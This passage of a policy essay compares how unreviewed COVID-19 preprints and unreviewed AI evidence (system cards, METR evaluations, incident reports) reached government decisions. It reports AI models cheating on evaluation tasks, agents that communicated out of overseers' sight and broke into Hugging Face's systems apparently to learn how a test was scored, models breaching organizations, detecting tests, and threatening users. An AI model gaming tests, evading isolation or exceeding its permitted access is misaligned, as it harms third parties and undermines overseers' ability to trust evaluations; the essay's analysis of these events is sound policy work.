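The figures in the middle column vary so much mainly because the teams counted different things. Davidson's team checked five important outcomes, such as deaths within 28 days, while the other review of trials counted any difference in outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions.

The gap between 17% and 4% in the last column is harder to explain. Brierley's sample came from the first four months of 2020, when authors were rushing, and the study's readers counted a conclusion as changed even if it still pointed the same way. Janda's team accepted any "similar" statement as a match. It also used the latest version of each preprint, so authors might already have fixed mistakes that early readers saw. One member of that team co-founded medRxiv, which is another reason not to rely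 on the lowest figure alone. An official reading a new COVID-19 preprint in spring 2020 should probably have expected a rate closer to Brierley's.

### Why trials changed less

Peer reviewers can ask for a clearer explanation or another analysis of a randomized trial, but they cannot change how it was run. By the time they see it, the investigators have already assigned the patients, chosen the main outcome and counted the deaths. RECOVERY's overall result for dexamethasone, for example, was the same in the preprint and the journal. In Davidson's sample, investigators had registered 76% of the trials before starting them, which made it harder to switch outcomes later.

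That stability applies only to finished analyses. Davidson and colleagues left out 13 trials because their preprints reported interim results and their journal articles reported final ones. The figures in those trials were the most likely to change, as Merck's did for molnupiravir.

They also cite an earlier comparison of 74 trials that found few important differences. Its researchers calculated the effects of several treatments with and without unpublished preprints. In 58 of 60 cases, adding the preprints did not change whether the treatment appeared to help, harm or do neither. One of the two exceptions was ivermectin, which seemed to keep patients off ventilators only when the preprints were included.

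Observational studies and models give researchers more choices about which comparison group to use, which factors to adjust for and what to assume. Researchers often make these choices after seeing the data, and reviewers can ask for different ones. New data also keep arriving. The estimate of Alpha's advantage and the ranking of COVID-19 as a cause of death among American children changed between the preprint and the journal version.

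Doron and Branch-Elliman conclude that findings from these designs often change substantially or never reach a journal. It is plausible that the findings often change substantially, but there is less evidence for this than they suggest. Nelson's estimates came largely from this kind of research and mostly changed little. Janda's team left models out of its comparison of results, so it could not test the claim. None of the broader studies in the table cleanly compares trials with models.

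Janda and colleagues found that within two years journals had published 83% of the trials, 78% of the observational studies and 75% of the models posted as preprints on medRxiv in September 2020. There were only 42 trials, so the gap between trials and the other types of study could easily be due to chance.

Doron and Branch-Elliman also estimate that almost half of preprints either change substantially or never pass peer review. They assume that a third are never published and that 17% of the rest undergo major changes, which gives 33% + (0.17 × 67%), or about 45%. The same calculation with Janda's 74% publication rate for COVID-19 preprints gives about 39%. Neither figure is an error rate, because authors may leave a sound paper unpublished for lack of time, and a major change may make a correct conclusion more precise.

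### Did officials choose better preprints?

Journals published 81% of the preprints in Evans's sample, compared with the 21% that the team gives for COVID-19 preprints overall. Most of the gap probably reflects how long researchers waited before counting publications, rather than good selection by the officials who compiled the digests.

Añazco, Nicolalde and colleagues (2021), in *Publication rate and citation counts for preprints released during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that journals had published only 5.7% of 5,061 early preprints by August 2020. Half of those preprints had been online for less than four months. The team thought this was enough time for publication, because another study had found that journals were accepting COVID-19 papers a median of six days after submission. They suggested that low quality might explain the low publication rate. But the six-day median covered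 only accepted papers, and in Janda's sample, the typical published preprint took six months to appear in a journal.

A fairer comparison for Evans's 81% is therefore Janda's 74%. The same problem affected the CDC's comparison for its Science Update, whose preprints had a publication rate of 55.3%. *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research* adds that studies of publication rates drew on different servers and types of research, so even 81% and 74% are not strictly comparable. Officials probably chose somewhat better preprints than average, but not nearly four times better.

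Government scientists had already selected the cited preprints, 7% of which had changes that affected guidance. The rate would probably be higher among preprints that a minister's adviser found through social media.

### What agreement with a journal can prove

All of these comparisons cover only preprints that also have a journal version, so they leave out the ones that failed most completely. The paper linking the coronavirus to HIV, the Surgisphere preprint on ivermectin and the Elgazzar trial all disappeared from their servers before any journal published them. Brierley and colleagues had an especially narrow sample, because only 4% of COVID-19 preprints had been published in a journal when they collected their data.

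Davidson's team tried to check for this by comparing trials published in journals with trials that remained preprints, and found them broadly similar in features such as size and funding. This is some reassurance about ordinary trials, but the comparison would not detect fraud, because someone who fabricates a trial can also make up its size.

A match between a preprint and its published version also doesn't show that either is right. The Bangladeshi mask trial would count as a success in most of these studies because its main result hardly changed, but the later criticism of how staff enrolled villagers applied to both versions.

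Reviewers also seem to have left many ordinary weaknesses in place. Bero and colleagues looked for "spin", which means presenting results more favorably than they deserve. Of their 67 studies, 23 had spin in both the preprint and the journal article, five had it only in the preprint, and one had it only in the journal article. Journals had published every trial in Davidson's sample, but only 12% of the trials had a low risk of bias.

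*An evaluation of the preprints produced at the beginning* followed 76 preprints from the first four months of the 2022 mpox outbreak and found much the same. Most changes in the numbers did not affect the main conclusions, but three reversed them. The evaluation rated the quality of preprints and published papers as similar, and generally low. It concluded that preprints were reliable enough to use in emergencies. The ratings support the more modest conclusion that waiting for a journal would not have made the evidence much better.

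Nelson's team tested more directly whether better preprints were more likely to be published. Among 67 preprints that outside experts had scored for a review service, higher scores did not predict publication, though the sample was too small to rule out a link. Still, if expert reviewers and journals often disagree about which papers are good, publication is a poor measure of whether a paper's findings are true.

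These studies also cannot isolate the effect of peer review, because authors may revise a paper in response to new data, a colleague's advice or public criticism. Some authors post their preprint only after a journal has reviewed it, so the "unreviewed" version includes the reviewers' corrections.

### Retractions

Journals have retracted more COVID-19 papers than preprint servers have withdrawn. Researchers in Delhi made one such count, covering the period to March 2022, which Science Chronicle (2025) described as overturning common assumptions about preprints. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* counted retractions up to December 2020, and *Characteristics of Retracted Research Articles About COVID-19 vs Other Topics* counted them up to May 2022.

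| Counted up to | Journal articles | Preprints | Preprints as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 31 | 15 | 33% |
| March 2022 | 143 | 40 | 22% |
| May 2022 | 101 | 37 | 27% |

The totals differ because the researchers used different sources and criteria. They are also raw counts, and preprints made up only about a quarter of the COVID-19 literature in late 2020. If that share stayed roughly the same, preprints were retracted at about the same rate as journal articles.

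Even a proper rate would be hard to interpret, because a retraction depends on somebody noticing a problem and acting on it. In the 2020 count, authors had made every preprint withdrawal that could be attributed to anyone, whereas journals' editors and publishers had themselves retracted 14 of the 31 articles. A flawed preprint may therefore stay online if its authors stand by it, although servers sometimes intervene, as they did with two of the ivermectin papers. Avissar-Whiting (2022) adds, in *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences*, that when a journal retracts an article, the server hosting the preprint has to be told.

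*Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Furuse, 2024) found that the retraction rate for COVID-19 papers was not especially high compared with papers on other diseases. Its data ended in 2022, two years before the French hydroxychloroquine paper was retracted, so they leave out some flawed papers that were retracted later.

### Wrong findings and uncorrected guidance

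A government can act on an unreviewed finding that turns out to be wrong, or leave its guidance in place after the finding has changed. The FDA made the first mistake with hydroxychloroquine but largely avoided the second by revoking the authorization soon after RECOVERY's result. Peru made both mistakes with ivermectin, and its health ministry was slow to act on its own institute's review.

The 35 or more uncorrected papers in Evans's study are mostly examples of the second mistake. Citing those preprints may have been reasonable at the time, and better screening at the start would not have helped much, because nobody could have known which estimates would change.

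Early guidance is also hard to reverse. Doron and Branch-Elliman describe a study, which one of them worked on, of prescribing in the US health system for military veterans. Doctors changed their prescribing soon after a preprint or press release and changed it little more when the journal article appeared. If the first report was wrong, a corrected journal article may reach doctors who have already made up their minds, so an agency has to announce the correction as clearly as the original advice.

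Tracking changes to preprints was feasible during the pandemic. Davidson's study drew on a continuously updated review of COVID-19 treatments, whose software alerted researchers when a preprint changed or appeared in a journal. Two researchers then independently extracted the new data. Automatic links between preprints and journal articles miss some papers, for instance when authors change the title, but an agency could have checked a list of 600 preprints by hand every few months.

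## How unreviewed findings reach AI policy

Officials who work on AI read arXiv papers, system cards, incident reports and reports from outside evaluators. Much of this material never goes to a journal or conference for review.

Officials also see some evidence before the public does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the new models' capabilities before the launch on 26 June. The government asked for a limited release first, so OpenAI began with a small group of trusted partners. The government made that request before outside scientists could read the card.

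METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of these models (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the model and to the raw text of its reasoning. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this condition, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI asked for changes.

International reviews draw on the same kinds of sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites arXiv papers and university working papers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that any snapshot of such a fast-moving field "requires a commitment to revision".

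### Preprints in AI policy research

In *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched the Web of Science database for papers with the keywords "AI" and "policy" and counted those that cited at least one arXiv paper.

| Year | United States | Europe | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 2018 | 31.4% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| 2020 | 28.5% | 22.0% | 24.7% |
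| 2021 | 43.6% | 31.3% | 41.3% |
| 2023 | 50.4% | 40.9% | 44.9% |
| 2024 | 37.8% | 38.4% | 42.2% |

Suh and colleagues link the growth to the pandemic and to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, particularly in the United States. But the pandemic explains the American figures poorly, because the largest jump came in 2018, two years before COVID-19, and the share fell in 2020. AI researchers were already posting their papers on arXiv, and policy writers probably became used to citing them from there.

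The shares may also overstate how much this research depends on unreviewed work. A paper counted if it had even one arXiv reference, and authors often cite the arXiv version of a paper that a conference has since reviewed. In machine learning, "policy" also means the rule a program uses to choose its actions, so the search may have picked up papers unrelated to government. The study covered academic papers, not official documents, so it gives only indirect evidence of what governments rely on.

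Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue in *Reproducibility* that AI researchers publish so fast and check one another's results so rarely that policymakers cannot easily tell sound findings from unreliable ones. They fear that companies will exploit the confusion to shape regulation. They want researchers to register their plans in advance, use larger samples and publish negative results. Their main examples of findings that failed to replicate come from economics, psychology and cancer biology. Journals had reviewed the original papers, so these proposals are more convincing than a call for more peer review would be.

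### A laboratory trial with nine successes

One AI study already met much of that standard, and its design makes it the closest counterpart to RECOVERY. One of the trial's organizers recalled in a post for METR that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew how much the model would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

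*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 used the internet alone and 77 used it together with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks, three of which formed a core series modelling how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence.

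The team registered its main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team changed the threshold for success on one task after the study ended but before unblinding, which is less worrying than changing it after seeing the groups' results.

Four people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The comparison therefore depended on nine successes, whereas RECOVERY's dexamethasone comparison included almost 1,600 deaths. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). At the top of that interval, the models would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

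The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial could therefore easily have missed a benefit large enough to matter for security.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

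The team pooled results from the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The result most plausibly reflects a modest benefit, but the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

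An official could easily mistake "no significant difference" for "no danger". The trial did not test trained scientists, who are better able to spot a model's mistakes, and it supplied the laboratory and materials. It covered only eight weeks and models from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

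The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. The main result was convenient for the Forum's members, but the registered plan and the blinding made it hard for anyone to influence that result.

The organizer drew five lessons for policy:

- **Timing:** Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so testing every release this way is impractical. Researchers should instead run trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use.
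- **Staff:** Skilled people were scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, but it took a team of four more than a year.
- **Experts:** Researchers should start piloting trials of whether AI helps trained scientists, which will be harder to design.
- **Interpretation:** Trials may underestimate what people can do with AI outside the study. In this one, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine.
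- **Safeguards:** Companies should build protections before a trial shows they are needed, because development can take months.

The twice-yearly schedule makes sense only if developers can respond to a bad result. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

### The MIT materials paper

The Elgazzar ivermectin preprint has a counterpart in a paper about AI and productivity. Aidan Toner-Rodgers wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) as a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He reported that a large American company had randomly introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, with the best nearly doubling their output and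 the bottom third gaining little.

At least two public institutions cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. One was the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Its *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*, dated 27 March 2025, summarized the findings as one of three case studies without mentioning that no journal had reviewed them.

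The other was the European Central Bank. On 1 April, its president cited the paper in *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025) as evidence that AI helps high performers most in complex work. There is no sign that either citation led to a decision.

MIT was already investigating by then. A computer scientist had questioned the research in January, according to *Radiologists use AI to automate tasks, not jobs*. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists thanked in the paper, took their concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in early February.

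On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It did not publish the outcome of its review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy. Confidentiality protects people from unproven accusations, but here it also meant that officials kept citing a paper that its most influential supporters had come to doubt.

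The paper did not name the company, so outsiders could not ask it whether the experiment had taken place. Officials could have noticed this weakness without inside information. As with Elgazzar's trial, the claim of random assignment could not support the findings if the data were unreliable.

The Congressional Research Service corrected its report quickly, removing the case study and quoting MIT's warning in a version dated 16 May. Removing the case study changed the report's message, because both remaining studies found that AI helped less experienced workers most. Evans and colleagues found far less correction in the COVID-19 digests they examined.

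The European Central Bank's online text of the speech still cited the paper in July 2026, with no correction. Lagarde had cited two other studies for the same point, so her argument did not depend on this one.

MIT also asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. MIT understood that only authors could request a withdrawal, and said that Toner-Rodgers had not followed its instruction to request one. Research Square, by contrast, had itself withdrawn the Elgazzar preprint.

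### METR's changing measurements

An honest measurement can also change after officials have seen it, as early estimates of Alpha's transmissibility did. METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need. It gives a model many software tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

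chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A four-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work reliably for four hours. One of the measure's main authors complained in a January post (METR, 2026) that people often misread it and overstate its precision.

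The shortage of long tasks is one reason for the imprecision. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot*, by an outside critic, had shown from METR's data that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range where the leading models of 2025 fell. The criticism was possible because METR had published its data, which Surgisphere never did.

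METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) explained that METR had made a mistake in regularization, a technique that penalizes extreme shapes in a fitted curve. Fixing it reduced recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Time horizons had recently grown about sixfold in nine months, so a 20% cut was equivalent to about five weeks of progress. The correction did not change the main conclusion.

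The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June exposed a bigger problem. The model often exploited loopholes or broke a task's rules, and METR had to decide how to count those attempts. Research & Development World gives the three results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval, 13 to 11,400) |
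| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At the earlier pace of growth, that gap would represent about 16 months of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the attempts did not solve the problem because it also removed data from some of the most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

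The lowest figure matters most to a business that wants the model to do honest work. But a rule that counts every attempt involving cheating as a failure tells little to an official who is worried about what the model could do when it ignores instructions. For that official, the most important result was probably the cheating itself, which METR had detected more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

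### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The investigation resembled the CDC's work on the Provincetown outbreak, where the agency also acted before it published the data. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, released their own reports.

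METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating while OpenAI thought they were isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The evidence for the basic finding is stronger than most unreviewed evidence about AI, because the victim reported the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. Why the agents did it is less certain. Investigators had to infer the cause from messages and written reasoning, which may not show what drove the agents' behavior, and they must have depended on OpenAI for many of those records. The cause matters for policy because better-designed tests might prevent a repeat if the scoring was at fault, but would help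 less if the agents have a more general tendency to ignore limits.

Anthropic also responded. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

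The US government's response was slower and less direct. In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

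It is hard to say how much the July intrusion influenced the accord, because OpenAI reported another agent incident between the two. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion.

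## Where the comparison between COVID-19 and AI evidence fails

The RECOVERY trial could test dexamethasone by counting deaths. Officials who work on AI rarely have such a direct measure, and they often depend on a company for their evidence. These differences matter for policy, though some are smaller than they first appear.

### Counting harm

Research teams that disagreed about hydroxychloroquine still agreed on what a death was. Official counts did have problems, and in August 2020 the UK government cut its death toll by more than 5,000 by counting only people who had died within 28 days of a positive test. But the rule was public, so anyone could see why the total had changed.

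With AI, officials often want to prevent a harm that has not happened yet, so they have to infer the risk from test scores. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that standardized tests are often poor measures of real-world effects. They cite a review of safety tests, which found that many mostly measured how capable a model was. A rising safety score may therefore mean only that the model has become more capable.

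A record without disasters is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. If the risk of disaster on each flight is *p*, the chance of nine safe flights is (1 − *p*)⁹, which is still 5% when *p* is 28%. Nine safe flights were therefore compatible with both a safe shuttle and a very dangerous one. The paper quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who conclude that estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is not meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate it.

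Unlike with dexamethasone, governments cannot calculate how many people a restriction on AI would protect. If they impose one and nothing goes wrong, they may never know whether it was needed, just as nobody can check Imperial's figure of 510,000 deaths.

The best reply is that there were real incidents in 2026 as well as test scores. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself. In December, the Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* mentioned recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Investigators can examine events like these without relying on a developer's tests.

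A list of incidents isn't enough to calculate a rate, as the FDA found with its reports of heart problems among patients on hydroxychloroquine. Nobody knows how many AI agents are running or how many attacks go unnoticed, and "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a better-written email to a fully automated break-in.

Governments can collect some data on outcomes themselves. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that two British government pilots used AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in computer systems. The number of these that engineers confirm would measure the models' abilities much better than a score on a public test. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than a low death rate in a trial.

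### Who holds the model

During the pandemic, many institutions had their own patients and virus samples. Danish researchers could check British estimates of Alpha's spread by studying Danish households, without needing permission from British researchers. By contrast, an AI developer usually holds the model and the records of what it did, and often the only test results.

Developers do not always share what they learn. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. OpenAI did publish a report on the Hugging Face intrusion, but no general rule of science required it to.

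The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, is the best-funded public body that regularly tests advanced models. It examines leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyberattack test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The Straits Times reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in just over five hours without human help.

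AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thought the models could do more than it had shown. That is reasonable as a view of the models' abilities, but the findings do not set a minimum for the danger to a real company, because the simulated network had no human defenders and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks.

Outside testers also work within limits that the developer sets. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer's terms. Testers could use the model with its safety filters off, and their longest continuous access before a release was between three and five weeks. The company capped their queries, but at a higher limit than for ordinary customers.

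Someone who can only send a model tasks and read its answers cannot inspect its internal workings or retrain it to see whether a hidden ability appears. Tests shortly before a release also cannot reveal what happened during months of development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so outside testers with a few weeks of access to a finished model might well have missed the problem. The AI Security Institute has started to look further inside companies, and has published early lessons from attacks on the internal monitors that developers use to watch their own models.

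It can do this work only while it has access, which proved fragile in the autumn of 2026:

- **1 September:** Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this had not happened with an Anthropic model before. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.
- **Late September:** News reports suggested that both leading American developers might now hold models back, as Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described. The Trump administration had reportedly told them to wait until US authorities judged the models secure.
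- **12 October:** The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits his lobbying in Washington.

Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that anyone who relied on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". During the pandemic, a foreign government could withhold its own data but could not stop British hospitals from studying British patients.

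Open-weight models partly avoid this problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run, inspect or modify it, as RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) explains. The British and American institutes assessed one such model, Kimi K3, without needing a company's permission. Its cyber abilities trailed those of the leading closed American models, according to the AI Security Institute.

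Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. Independent scientists can therefore study abilities close to the frontier, but a few months late. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, officials may have only a few months to act before people can download a model with a similar ability.

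### How long a finding lasts

The most capable AI model may be outdated before anyone has finished checking a finding about it, whereas dexamethasone works as well now as it did in June 2020.

Epoch AI ranks models with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for nearly as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the analysis in July 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, a more useful figure for policy than GPT-4's year.

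Janda and colleagues found that a typical medRxiv preprint took about six months to reach a journal. At the recent pace, the lead in AI would change three or four times in that period. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had the same problem.

The seven-week figure overstates how quickly findings become outdated, though, because each new leader now improves on the last by less. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 index points a year since September 2024, or about 2 points every seven weeks. That is much smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-5.5's score, which has a confidence interval of about 156 to 166. A new leader may therefore be only slightly better than the old one, and much of what testers learned will probably still apply.

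How long a test result stays useful also depends on what the testers found. If a model can carry out a certain attack, the next leading model very likely can too, so evidence of a dangerous ability usually stays useful. If a model fails, the result offers little reassurance about its successor. Findings about behavior, such as how often a model cheats, are harder to apply to the next leading model, whether they are worrying or reassuring, because it may come from a different company with different training methods. Officials should therefore put an expiry date on reassuring test results and be slower to discard worrying ones.

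Some pandemic findings also went out of date. One dose of Pfizer's vaccine protected less well against Delta than against Alpha, and the UK shortened the interval between doses as Delta spread. Vaccine policy is therefore a better precedent than dexamethasone for findings like these. But new variants took over no more than once every few months, and health agencies could reuse the same methods to study each one.

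AI tests become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks usually become too easy within one to three years and then can't distinguish good models from better ones. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. RECOVERY never had to replace its measure of success, because 28-day survival remains a useful measure as treatments improve.

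### What waiting for review means

In 2020, many doctors saw unreviewed papers as a temporary exception, but machine-learning researchers had been posting papers on arXiv for years. Both strong and weak AI papers usually appear there first, so an official learns very little about a paper's quality from knowing that it is a preprint.

In June 2020, a cautious health minister could have waited a month for RECOVERY's journal article. But system cards and incident reports never go to a journal or conference, so a government that waited for them to be reviewed would ignore them permanently.

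Peer review of AI research, where it happens, is overloaded. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 submissions that year. Authors submitted in May and heard back in September, long enough for the top model to change at least twice. Decisions are also inconsistent. In 2021, the organizers sent 882 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them, and one rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

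Bommasani thinks the AI field's larger problem is that it has no established way to reach a scientific consensus for policymakers. He notes that public health has a common system, GRADE, for rating the certainty of evidence. The International AI Safety Report accepts unreviewed work if its experts judge the source original, influential and open about its methods and limitations. This is sensible, but it depends on the experts' judgment, and the report takes many months to write.

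He wants NeurIPS to organize the search for consensus, using the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. The IPCC states its confidence on fixed scales and records disagreement, which would be very useful for AI. But it has produced six main reports in 37 years, which is too slow for AI. SPI-M-O is a faster example, since it agreed on its consensus statements within days.

NeurIPS may also be too close to the companies that governments want to regulate. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers there in 2023, according to Casper and colleagues. Bommasani acknowledges the concern but thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage it. Those rules would need to be strict, because a company could influence the choice of questions as well as the answers.

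The difference in review culture between medicine and AI weakens the comparison less than it seems to. Dexamethasone was a safer choice than hydroxychloroquine for reasons other than journal review. The most useful checks were a registered study plan, an independent monitoring committee and several teams working on the same question. AI researchers could adopt all of these without changing how they publish.

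### Powers over developers

A medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market until the company provides enough data. An AI developer can generally release a model without a license, even when the evidence is missing, so the government has to justify intervening.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself, including by accessing their source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

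On paper, these powers are close to those the MHRA and the FDA have after they authorize a medicine. But companies do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model, and they have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the rules. The Commission will also need staff who can test models and interpret what companies provide, since access to source code is of little use without that expertise.

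Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. An auditor could examine internal records that outside testers never see, which might solve part of the access problem. But if the leading model keeps changing every seven weeks, about eight more models will take the lead between December 2026 and the start of 2028.

The federal government has mostly relied on promises. In August 2026, it completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which Stanciuc (2026) describes as voluntary in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House accord that followed in September cannot be enforced in court either. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the administration has not said how it will check whether companies follow such agreements.

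In October, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. This would be an improvement if the government enforces it. Compulsory reports would give officials a more complete count of incidents.

The American testing center has become less open. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politicians could soften the center's findings, while others hope being closer to the president will bring it more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

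The US government does have some power over AI companies. In June, it imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users. IT Pro describes a dispute over a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, although it suggested that the weakness was narrow. The government lifted the restrictions after the company tightened its safeguards and offered officials more early access.

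This intervention was faster than the FDA's withdrawal of hydroxychloroquine and required no licensing law. But the FDA published a memorandum setting out the trials and laboratory data behind its decision, so outside scientists could check it for mistakes. Export controls exist to protect national security and are a poor substitute for a process in which a company presents its evidence and officials explain their answer. The UK's temporary loss of access also shows how easily a government can use informal pressure to reduce scrutiny.

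### Faster and cheaper experiments

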